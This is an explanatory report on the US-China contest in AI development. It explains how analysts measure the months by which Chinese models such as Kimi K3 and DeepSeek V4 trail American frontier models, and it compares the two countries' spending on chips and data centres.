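# The US-China contest in AI and how a lead in AI development can be lost

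## Who is competing and what it means to lead

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and "agents" that carry out long tasks on a computer. American companies have had the best models since 2023. Chinese companies have followed some months behind, with far less money and under American export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools. Politicians, investors and researchers in both countries argue about who is ahead and by how much, partly because they often mean different things by "ahead".

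### How developers make a large model

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its predictions depend on its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers. A model often has more than a trillion of them, and training is the process of finding good values for them.

AI development requires chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first designed GPUs for video games, but they are also very good at the matrix arithmetic that models consist of. Development also requires data, beginning with text from the public internet. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China, writes that the leading American laboratories add search results, social media feeds, scientific publications, old microfilm that must be converted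 into usable text, and labelled examples from outside suppliers.

During a training run, the model predicts the next token in a passage. The software compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Thousands of GPUs repeat this in parallel for weeks or months. Some GPUs always fail along the way, so engineers design the run to continue when they do. The Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max, a 2025 model, on 36 trillion tokens this way.

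This produces a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Further training makes it useful, partly through imitation of good answers and increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program and the training strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. Reinforcement learning can make a large difference without a new base model. The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, three months after Kimi K3, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, concluded that the two share a base. The newer model received much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task.

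Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, and more of it has tended to bring more capability. The evidence is a set of regularities called scaling laws, in which performance improves predictably as developers increase the parameters, the data and the training compute. A bigger model can store finer patterns, and more data contains more patterns to find, but both increase the number of arithmetic operations that training requires. By Luong's figures, the largest publicly known American training run of 2025, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The largest Chinese run listed, for Qwen3-Max, took 1.5 × 10^25, about a thirty-third as much.

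The returns diminish, though, with each generation needing far more compute for another modest step. Luong argued in March 2026 that the American bet on ever bigger models was running into this limit, since some of the gains of 2025 came from better designs and better further training. That seems right about model size but less right about compute, because reinforcement learning and letting a model reason at length before it answers also use a lot of it. Chinese developers who have less compute have not concluded that it no longer matters. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026) reports a talk on 3 December in which Zhu Wenjia, a manager in the model team at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, called continued scaling of compute and data necessary to reach the upper limit of intelligence.

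### The companies and their models

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the top of the field as largely a contest among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's leading public model is Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's is GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's is Gemini 4. All three companies keep their models' weights, or trained parameters, private and sell access over the internet. Meta, Nvidia, xAI and Amazon also build models. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights and run it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks it as the best American open-weight model.

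China has many more developers close to the top. Gul counted dozens, including some unlikely ones. The food-delivery company Meituan released a model in June 2026 that by the end of the month reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers buy access to models. Six companies come up most often.

- DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund and became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model upset American stock markets. Its latest model is V4.1-Flash-1017, from October 2026, which Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, included in their survey of open models. DeepSeek said that the September version of V4.1-Flash beat Kimi K3 on several tests, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026).
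- Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is the strongest open-weight model from any country on Raschka's ranking. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.
- Z.ai, a spin-off from Tsinghua University, opened GLM-5.4 to paying subscribers on 23 November. It has promised the weights once it finishes "safety hardening", as Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, noted. A bulletin from a Chinese business news service, 第一财经's *AI进化速递* (2026), expected a new model with three trillion parameters from the company in December.
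- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, has given away many of its Qwen models, but it launched its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, in November without releasing the weights.
- ByteDance offers Seed 2.1, which dates from June, through its Doubao assistant and a paid interface for programmers, as 杨 (2026), in *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*, reported. ByteDance keeps its leading models proprietary, and headlines in DoNews' *字节Seed* collection have it discussing a successor with more than five trillion parameters.
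- Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, released Hy4 on 4 November, according to a headline listed alongside 第一财经's *火山引擎推出新一代豆包语音合成模型Seed TTS 3.0* (2026).

The common description of Chinese AI as open and American AI as closed fits only some Chinese companies. Luong wrote in March that China had gone "all in" on openness. As of December, Moonshot and DeepSeek can fairly be called open, Z.ai has promised to be, and the flagship models of Alibaba and ByteDance are not. Brand and Lambert reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had proposed requiring government approval before companies share frontier AI models abroad, although under the draft, open-source technology would be approved automatically.

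### Frontier, lag and capability gap

The frontier is the highest level of capability that any AI model has reached by a given date. In practice, only publicly released models count, because outsiders cannot test unreleased ones. Laboratories may well have reached the same level earlier in private, as Raschka pointed out, so the real frontier may be higher than the public one.

The lag is the time between a leader's model first reaching some level of capability and a follower's model reaching it. Raschka, for example, calculated a lag of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 64 days before Moonshot published the weights. The lag would be 52 days if it were measured to 23 October, when Moonshot began to sell access.

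A capability gap is the difference in measured ability between two models at the same date. It is measured in points on a test, or as the odds that people prefer one model's answer to the other's. On the day Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its index and gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). We cannot work out from this three-point gap alone how many months Moonshot needed to close it.

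Gap and lag can move in opposite directions. Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that a leader improves by 10 points a month until July of the first year and by 2 points a month after that, while a follower improves by 7.5 points a month throughout.

| Date | Leader's score | Follower's score | Capability gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | 100 | 70 | 30 points | 3 months |
| January, year 2 | 172 | 160 | 12 points | 6 months |

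In the first January, the follower has just reached 70, a score the leader passed the previous October. A year later, it reaches 160, which the leader had in July. Because the leader slowed down, the follower has closed more than half of the gap in points but is now twice as far behind in time. If the leader had sped up instead, the gap in points could have widened while the lag in time got shorter. To check a claim that China "is closing the gap", readers therefore need to know the unit, such as points or months.

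### Four things people call the lead

Even after choosing a unit of comparison, "the lead" may refer to the best research, the best model, the most used product or the most compute. A competitor that leads in one of these also leads in the others less often than one might expect.

A company can publish a good design idea early and still trail its rivals, because building the best model also takes chips, data and a great deal of engineering. ByteDance's work on looped transformers is an example. An ordinary transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, passes data through each of its layers once. A looped transformer passes data through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. ByteDance researchers published a looped model, Ouro, in October 2025. Nearly a year later, reports said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a similar architecture,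 and Z.ai adopted a looped design for GLM-5.4 in November 2026. Yet Zhu conceded in the December talk that ByteDance still trailed OpenAI and Anthropic by a fairly clear margin.

Most rankings measure which model is best. According to Raschka's figures for 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was the best model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind.

It is harder to say which country leads in use, because the answer depends on whether one counts downloads or revenue. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to a US House committee in April that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. American companies still earned far more from their models. A product can also be popular without having the best model. DoNews reported, for example, that Doubao had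 passed 100 million daily users by December 2025.

The United States is far ahead in compute, and Chan told the committee that the country would hold "the decisive advantage" if only compute and a race to the most powerful AI mattered. Compute is less closely tied to leadership among individual companies. xAI had the largest known training run of 2025, but Gul, writing in November 2026, did not include it among the three companies competing at the frontier.

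Of the four leads, the phrase "months behind" describes the one in models. Research and compute are better thought of as inputs to that lead.

### A country leads through its best laboratory

Companies train AI models, so a country's lead has to be measured through its companies. A lead usually means the gap between the best American model and the best Chinese one, regardless of which companies made them. It doesn't depend on the quality of the average laboratory or the number of laboratories in each country.

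A country can keep its lead while its companies change places. Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), because four American companies had released newer models. Google fell behind OpenAI after ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and later caught up, and the American lead over China did not depend on which of them was ahead.

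A national lead can also depend on a single company. When Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on one index in October, the best models from OpenAI and Google stood at 53. Only Anthropic scored higher, so without it a Chinese model would have ranked first. This was one index on one day, and other tests may rank the models differently, but it suggests that the United States was relying on a single laboratory for its lead at that moment.

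Gul sees China's many developers as protection against this kind of dependence, since one or two can fail without taking the country out of the contest. This is a good argument that China can stay close to the leaders, but a weaker one that it can overtake them. Having twenty laboratories that are each three months behind does not by itself close the gap, although more attempts raise the chance that one of them finds something the leaders have missed.

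### Two aims that are easy to confuse

The United States and China may not be racing toward the same goal. Many American laboratories say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. One possible aim is to build AGI first. Another is to spread AI through the economy, into factories, hospitals and government offices, and for this a cheap model that is good enough may be more useful than the best one.

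Chan testified that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a "general-purpose technology" that improves many sectors, rather than to build AGI. He cited the 2017 national AI plan and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative, both of which aim to put AI into manufacturing, health care, research and public services. He said China is running "several different AI races", in model efficiency, in adoption, and in robots and other physical machines. Luong adds that the Chinese term often translated as "artificial general intelligence" means broadly capable AI in official documents, without implying that it equals a human mind. English readers can therefore easily misread a text about factory productivity as describing an AGI programme.

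This account seems accurate about the government's published plans, which do not mention a race to AGI, but it is less reliable as a guide to what Chinese companies want. Chan himself noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI, and ByteDance, one of China's richest technology companies, has since been more explicit. Zhu said that AGI was still at an early stage and that ByteDance would concentrate its resources on scaling in pursuit of it, even though it was not sure of reaching the front.

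It is also unclear how firmly Beijing holds its preference. Chan traced China's approach partly to limited access to compute and capital, and Luong left open whether China chose it freely or out of necessity. If it was necessity, more chips could change the aim. Although the stated policy is decent evidence of what China is doing now, it is a rather poor guide to what China would do if AGI looked close and affordable.

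The aims matter because they determine how much a short delay matters. A country that wants better factories loses little by getting each model a few months late. For a country that believes the first very powerful AI will settle the contest, a lead of a few months might be decisive, provided that the country still holds it when that AI is built. Such a country needs to know how long a lead in AI lasts and what ends it.

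## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Researchers in 2026 estimated the lag at between about five weeks and eight months, and some headlines put it at zero. Most of this spread comes from differences in how they measured it, and much less from disagreement about which models are good. The Chinese flagship models released from July to November 2026 seem to have been about two to six months behind at release. Where a model falls in that range depends mostly on which tests one trusts.

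### Looking back for a match

The usual way to turn test scores into a lag is to find when an American model first scored as high as the Chinese one. Raschka arrived at a lag of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in four steps.

1. Put the models on one scale. Raschka chose the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October to follow models over time. The company's better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests from version to version, so old and new scores on it do not compare well.
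2. Take the follower's score, which was 337 points.
3. Go back through the best scores of public models with private weights, and find the first of at least 337. Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level on 1 September.
4. Subtract the dates. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, 64 days later.

By 3 December the same subtraction gave 93 days, although neither model had changed. Kimi's score and the date on which Fable 5.1 matched it are fixed, so the lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, and then it drops suddenly. A release-day figure therefore measures the lag at a low point. Raschka's release-day figures for earlier Chinese models were 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

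How far Chinese models appear to trail American ones depends on when the gap is measured. After Kimi K3 in July 2026, Chinese companies released only "Flash" models, built for speed and low cost, until late October. Meanwhile OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagships. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘宗明, 2026) described how people in China began to ask whether the country's models were finished. A measurement in mid-October would have shown China slipping, but one taken two weeks later would have shown it catching up.

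Looking back also tends to understate the lag slightly. Suppose the best American score jumps from 320 to 345 in a single release. A follower with 337 points is then matched to the date of that release, though with smoother progress the Americans would have passed 337 earlier. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) accounted for this in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by using the dates of both the last American model below the follower's score and the first one above it. On the Intelligence Index, this put Kimi K3 between 37 and 49 days behind when Moonshot announced it.

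None of this predicts how long China will need to reach the current frontier, which stood at 368 points on 3 December, 31 above Kimi K3.1 Pro. In July, scaling01 made a forecast by extending trend lines for the two countries. The Chinese line reached the level of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, which would be eleven months after Anthropic launched that model on 7 April 2026. Looking back along the same lines gave a delay of about six months.

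The forecast now looks too pessimistic about China. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 had rated almost level with Mythos Preview. If both ratings are right, China took about six and a half months to catch up, although the comparison mixes two indexes. Such forecasts also assume that nothing else changes, including American chip rules.

### Ability, difficulty and odds

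The best-known official estimates come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested (CAISI 2026).

CAISI borrowed its method from item response theory, which psychologists developed to score exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

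p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The chance approaches 100% for much easier tasks and zero for much harder ones. CAISI collected results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results. Because every task's difficulty is on the same scale, CAISI can rate a model that hasn't taken every test.

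The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are e^(θ − δ). When two models try the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI scales the scores so that every extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so by this formula GPT-5.5's odds of success on the same task are about fourteen times as high (10^(460/400)).

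The practical effect of fourteen times the odds depends on the task. If DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5 has about 93%, and if DeepSeek's has 10%, GPT-5.5 has 61%. If DeepSeek's has 99%, GPT-5.5 has 99.9%, a difference hardly anybody would notice. The gap between the models on CAISI's individual benchmarks varies in much the same way.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
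|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024, competition mathematics for schools | Public | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | Public | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to software | Public | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | Semi-private | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench, moving programs to another language | Private | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | Public | 71% | 32% |

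The difference in odds on any one of these benchmarks is much smaller than fourteenfold. The largest, on the hacking challenges, is about fivefold. The overall figure can be higher because each benchmark mixes tasks of very different difficulty. If DeepSeek's model solved three tasks 1%, 50% and 99% of the time, it would average 50%. With fourteen times the odds on each task, GPT-5.5 would average only about 69%. "Fourteen times the odds" is therefore a correct reading of CAISI's scale, but it does not mean that GPT-5.5 gets nearly fourteen times as much work done.

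Like Raschka, CAISI measured the lag by looking back for an American model of similar ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. CAISI also fitted a trend line to each country's best models, and the American line ran about eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

Three months later the lag looked shorter. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of six months. On hacking tasks alone, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of about four months.

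### Objections to CAISI's method

Some people will suspect that CAISI, an American government agency, found Chinese models to be behind because it picked tests on which they do badly. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before it had DeepSeek's results. That is a good answer to the charge of picking tests after the fact, but it does not show that the benchmarks represent what people use AI for.

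GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within about seven points of each other on six of the nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics, where both were close to full marks, so the rating gap depends heavily on the other three, which are ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and the hacking challenges. CAISI gave hacking the same weight as each of the four other fields, although it had only one current benchmark, and estimated DeepSeek's score on that benchmark from only some of the tasks.

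The list of benchmarks had also changed by July. The GLM-5.2 results include no abstract puzzles, one of DeepSeek's weak points, and add a second hacking benchmark. This change could explain some of the apparent fall in the gap from eight months to six.

A more technical objection is that the formula gives each model a single ability score, which implies that a model that is better at one kind of task is better at all of them. Real models are uneven, and a Chinese model could match American ones at building web pages but be far behind at hacking. CAISI says it chose the simple version because it predicts results well. That may be true on average, but an average over such different skills is hard to interpret.

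Test settings also affect scores. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower. Tests of agents also have to limit how much text a model may process, which can lower the scores of models that work at length. In Artificial Analysis's October tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 points at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest. To limit such effects, CAISI used the developers' recommended settings and checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond. Its estimate of an eight-month lag is probably a fair measure of how DeepSeek V4 Pro did on demanding tests, but a less reliable measure of how far behind a typical user would have found it.

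### Longer averages

Epoch AI, a research group, uses a form of item response theory to combine many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That average covers open-weight models from any country, and the seven-month average for Chinese models goes back to 2023, so the two figures don't show that China's lag fell from seven months to four. Both also appear to predate Kimi K3.

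Individual ratings on this index are rather uncertain. Epoch gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, 151.6 points, with a range of about 148 to 159. At the low end, the earliest American model to match it would be GPT-5, which is more than eight months older. At the high end, it would be level with GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days after Kimi. The lag is less uncertain than this range suggests, because the errors in different models' ratings are partly correlated. Still, there is some reason to doubt a single model's lag when it is given to a decimal place.

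Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% in March 2026. This is a difference in capability rather than a lag in time, and it is hard to tell whether it is large or small, because the percentage depends on where the scale starts. On Epoch's index, for example, GPT-5.5 scores only about 5% higher than GPT-5, but OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from one to the other.

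In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to catch the first leading closed model in each of three eras of language models. They gave each era its own benchmarks, because developers eventually master any test and it can no longer be used to distinguish models. For models that reason at length before answering, catching up took 8.5 months, from OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 to an updated DeepSeek-R1 in May 2025. For agents, it took 4.8 months, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6. They concluded that the time halves with each era.

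Three eras are a small sample for a trend. The measure also shows how long a breakthrough stays exclusive, not how far followers are behind the current leader. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had released two stronger Opus models. OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average in the era of agents, compared with every 213 days in the first era, so a follower can now catch up to each model faster without getting much closer to the current leader.

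### Why the estimates disagree

The biggest source of disagreement seems to be whether the developers could see the test. Public benchmark questions can end up in a model's training data by accident, and a company can also train on very similar tasks. Both are much harder with a held-out benchmark, whose questions are not public. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. On CAISI's tests, which included held-out ones, the same model was eight months behind.

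A change to the Intelligence Index in October gives a cleaner comparison. On the old version, Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. A few days after Moonshot opened access to Kimi, Artificial Analysis published a new version in which tests with private questions or held-out answers made up 60% of the score. Claude still scored 58, but Kimi scored 46, so the gap grew to 12 points although neither model had changed.

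Secrecy probably does not explain all of this. The new version also has different tasks, with more science and harder programming, and Kimi did particularly badly on a set of scientific research tasks, scoring 34% against GPT-6 Astra's 63%. On another test in the same index, of work in a computer's command line, Kimi had the best score of any model. In CAISI's table, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worst on hacking challenges that are public, which also suggests that secrecy is not the whole explanation. Chinese models seem to have real weaknesses, as well as some scores that overstate their ability.

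Even within one field, the measured lag can differ by months depending on the kind of task. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports testing GLM-5.2 on two kinds of hacking task. The model was about four months behind on 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, and nearly seven months behind on a long simulated attack that requires many steps in a row. AISI had found lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. It treated the longer tasks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them, and it thought its setup slightly underestimated the open models.

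The gap on a given date can also look different in months than in points. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. It used measurements by the research organisation METR of the length of task that a model can complete half the time. METR defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs for it. For closed models this length doubles about every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means that the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open model can. If the length doubled every three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long. The blogger thezvi made the same point in *On Kimi K3*, writing that the lag had shrunk in months but "the months are denser now".

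Finally, many estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, but readers take them as comparisons of China with the US. For most of 2026 this did little harm, because the best open-weight models were Chinese and China's closed models were no better. On Epoch's index in April, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored slightly lower than the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released the same day. Treating open-weight models as a stand-in for China is less safe now that Alibaba and ByteDance keep their flagships closed. If one of those became China's best model, a ranking of open-weight models would exclude it and make China look further behind than it is. The same ranking would make China look closer than it is if an American company such as Amazon took the lead among open-weight models.

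### Kimi K3 as a test case

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within days people cited it as proof that the American lead was gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* pointed to Arena, a site that ranks models by people's votes on their answers. Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. In Arena's broader ranking of text answers, it had passed Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40% less. Axios contrasted this with CAISI's finding in the spring that Chinese models trailed by eight months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also argued that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional view that Chinese models lagged by six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

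Moonshot's own results looked nearly as good. scaling01 counted 35 benchmarks in them, and Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested hacking, biology, very long documents or serious mathematics.

A week after the announcement, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities, which Moonshot had left out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a hacking benchmark, while the top American models averaged 76%. Shen (2026) used this comparison as the headline figure in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of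 ten attempts, while the two most reliable models finished it in six and seven.

These results show that Kimi K3 had not caught up at everything, but they cover only one field, so they cannot establish an overall lag. Kimi's overall hacking rating also came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so UK AISI and CAISI gave it a wider margin of error than the other models' ratings. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, which makes the test of ability fairer, but ordinary customers do not get those versions. Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open-weight models, which scored 24% and reached step 11.

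Kimi K3 also showed weaknesses on broader tests. In early results from Epoch, it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on a set of very hard mathematics problems. The analyst scaling01 used these and other results to calculate a preliminary score on Epoch's index, which put Kimi K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. scaling01's earlier estimate, based on the Intelligence Index, was 37 to 49 days. thezvi thought the lag was at least four months and most likely six.

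People who used Kimi K3 or looked closely at its results were impressed, with reservations. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, called its scores exceptionally strong but saw a brittleness that suggested Moonshot had tuned it to the benchmarks. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a direct competitor, so he is not a neutral critic. Cloutier and colleagues, who had less reason to be harsh, reported something similar. Kimi K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on their own tests, but their staff preferred Fable for daily work. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better tools and largely to the limits of benchmarks.

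Mozilla, which favours open models, also found that Kimi K3's performance varied by task. It led in website coding, was almost level with GPT-5.6 Sol in command-line work, and was 92 points behind Fable 5 in professional office work. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 92-point gap means that judges would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, as a possible reason for the variation.

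Axios was right that Kimi K3 was cheap and good enough to compete with the flagship American models for many customers, and that the lag had fallen below eight months. But its headline was exaggerated. Two American models ranked above Kimi K3 even on the index most favorable to it, and on harder tests it was at least four months behind.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max

Kimi K3.1 Pro followed the same pattern in the autumn. When its weights came out, it was 64 days behind on the Progress Index but 12 points short of the leader on the new Intelligence Index. American companies had released several much stronger models in September, so a model could match the best of 1 September and still be well short of the best of late October.

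AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks and published the results on 8 December in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi was the first open-weight model to perform about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which AISI treats as the closed frontier as of its release in June 2026. Kimi was released in October, which puts the lag at four to five months. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July, when it estimated four to seven months. Neither model completed the hardest network.

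This is probably the best single piece of evidence on how far Chinese models currently trail in one important skill. The tests were new, so Moonshot had no chance to train for them, and they required long chains of actions, at which Chinese models had been weak. The result suggests that Chinese developers kept up with the unusually fast progress at the frontier this spring but did not narrow the gap much.

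Much less evidence is available on Qwen4-Max. Raschka's comparison leaves it out because Alibaba has not released the weights, and neither CAISI nor AISI appears to have published a test of it.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

All of these estimates compare release dates, but a company may finish a model long before releasing it. According to Cloutier and colleagues, 218 days passed between the end of training for OpenAI's GPT-4 and its public release. They also estimate that, if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, about 114 days passed before the release of Fable 5.

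Kimi K3's lag can be considerably longer if it is counted from before the American model's public release. Fable 5, released to the public in June, was the earliest model to score higher than Kimi K3 on the Intelligence Index, which gives the lag of 37 days. But Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, as scaling01 noted, and the company launched it on 7 April as part of a special project. Mythos Preview was probably at least as good as Fable 5. If so, the lag is 100 days from its launch and 142 days from its first use inside Anthropic.

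On Epoch's index, however, Mythos Preview does not change the lag, because older public models had already beaten Kimi K3's score. A model withheld from the public affects the measured lag only when the Chinese model is close to the public frontier. Withheld American models therefore cause the most distortion in the estimates that show China closest behind.

Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so these add to the lag only if American companies wait longer to release theirs. scaling01 thinks they do, because they test more thoroughly for safety, and suggests this could add another month to the lag. Cloutier and colleagues reply that long delays are nothing new. This is a fair point about the trend, because if American companies have always waited, waiting cannot explain why the measured lag has shrunk.

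Comparing release dates can hide part of the lag. Suppose an American company finishes a model 114 days before releasing it, and a Chinese rival waits only 30 days. The 30-day figure is made up, since outsiders rarely learn when a Chinese company finished training. If the Chinese model is released 64 days after the American one, the Chinese company finished its model 148 days after the American company did.

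## How much each country invests in AI

Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier on much smaller budgets. *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* (Yap, 2026) put China's funds at a tenth of America's. Other widely quoted figures imply ratios of about a sixth and less than a twentieth. These figures don't really contradict each other, because they cover different kinds of money.

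### Company spending on chips and data centres

Most of the money goes on capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on lasting assets. For AI, this mainly means chips, servers and data centres.

The most useful estimate for China comes from *Examining China’s AI Financing*, published in September 2026 by the American research firm Rhodium Group. Rhodium surveyed 13 Chinese companies and projected AI capital expenditure of 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, 103% more than in 2025. It estimated American data centre investment at about $800 billion. The American figure is nearly six times the Chinese one, but the two aren't perfectly comparable because the American figure includes some data centres that do ordinary cloud work.

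ByteDance is a bigger complication because it is one of China's largest spenders on AI but is not among the 13 companies, which include Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and the three big state telecom operators. Rhodium describes the 13 as listed firms, although Huawei is not listed, and ByteDance is private. Yet Rhodium names ByteDance's plan as the largest contributor to this year's increase, so the 932 billion yuan very probably includes it.

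Outsiders do not know how large that plan is. In early May, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported more than 200 billion yuan, or $30 billion. Less than three weeks later, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that the company was discussing as much as $70 billion. The Next Web's *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* noted that sources disagree about whether the $70 billion was a decision or only a scenario. ByteDance publishes no accounts that could settle the question.

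The ratio of Chinese to American investment depends on how much ByteDance spends and whether Rhodium counted it. If Rhodium assumed $70 billion and ByteDance spends $30 billion, China's total falls to $99 billion, or 12% of the American figure. If Rhodium left ByteDance out, adding $70 billion brings the total to $209 billion, or 26%.

The credit-rating agency Moody's reached a similar result to Rhodium's. According to an AI-generated digest of its report, published by the Chinese business magazine Caixin (2026), Moody's expects China's leading technology companies to spend $140–165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027. It expects the six largest American hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres and rent out computing, to spend over $785 billion in 2026. That puts the Chinese companies' spending at 18–21% of the American companies'. In their accounts for April to June, Alibaba,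 Tencent and Baidu together reported capex of about 132 billion yuan ($20 billion), while Meta alone reported $31 billion.

Capex leaves out computing power that a company rents. In the same quarter, Tencent made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments on top of its capex, which was only slightly larger. American companies also rent heavily. Moody's counted about $1.2 trillion of data centre lease commitments at the six largest, including over $820 billion for leases that had not yet begun. Counting rented capacity therefore might not improve China's position relative to the US.

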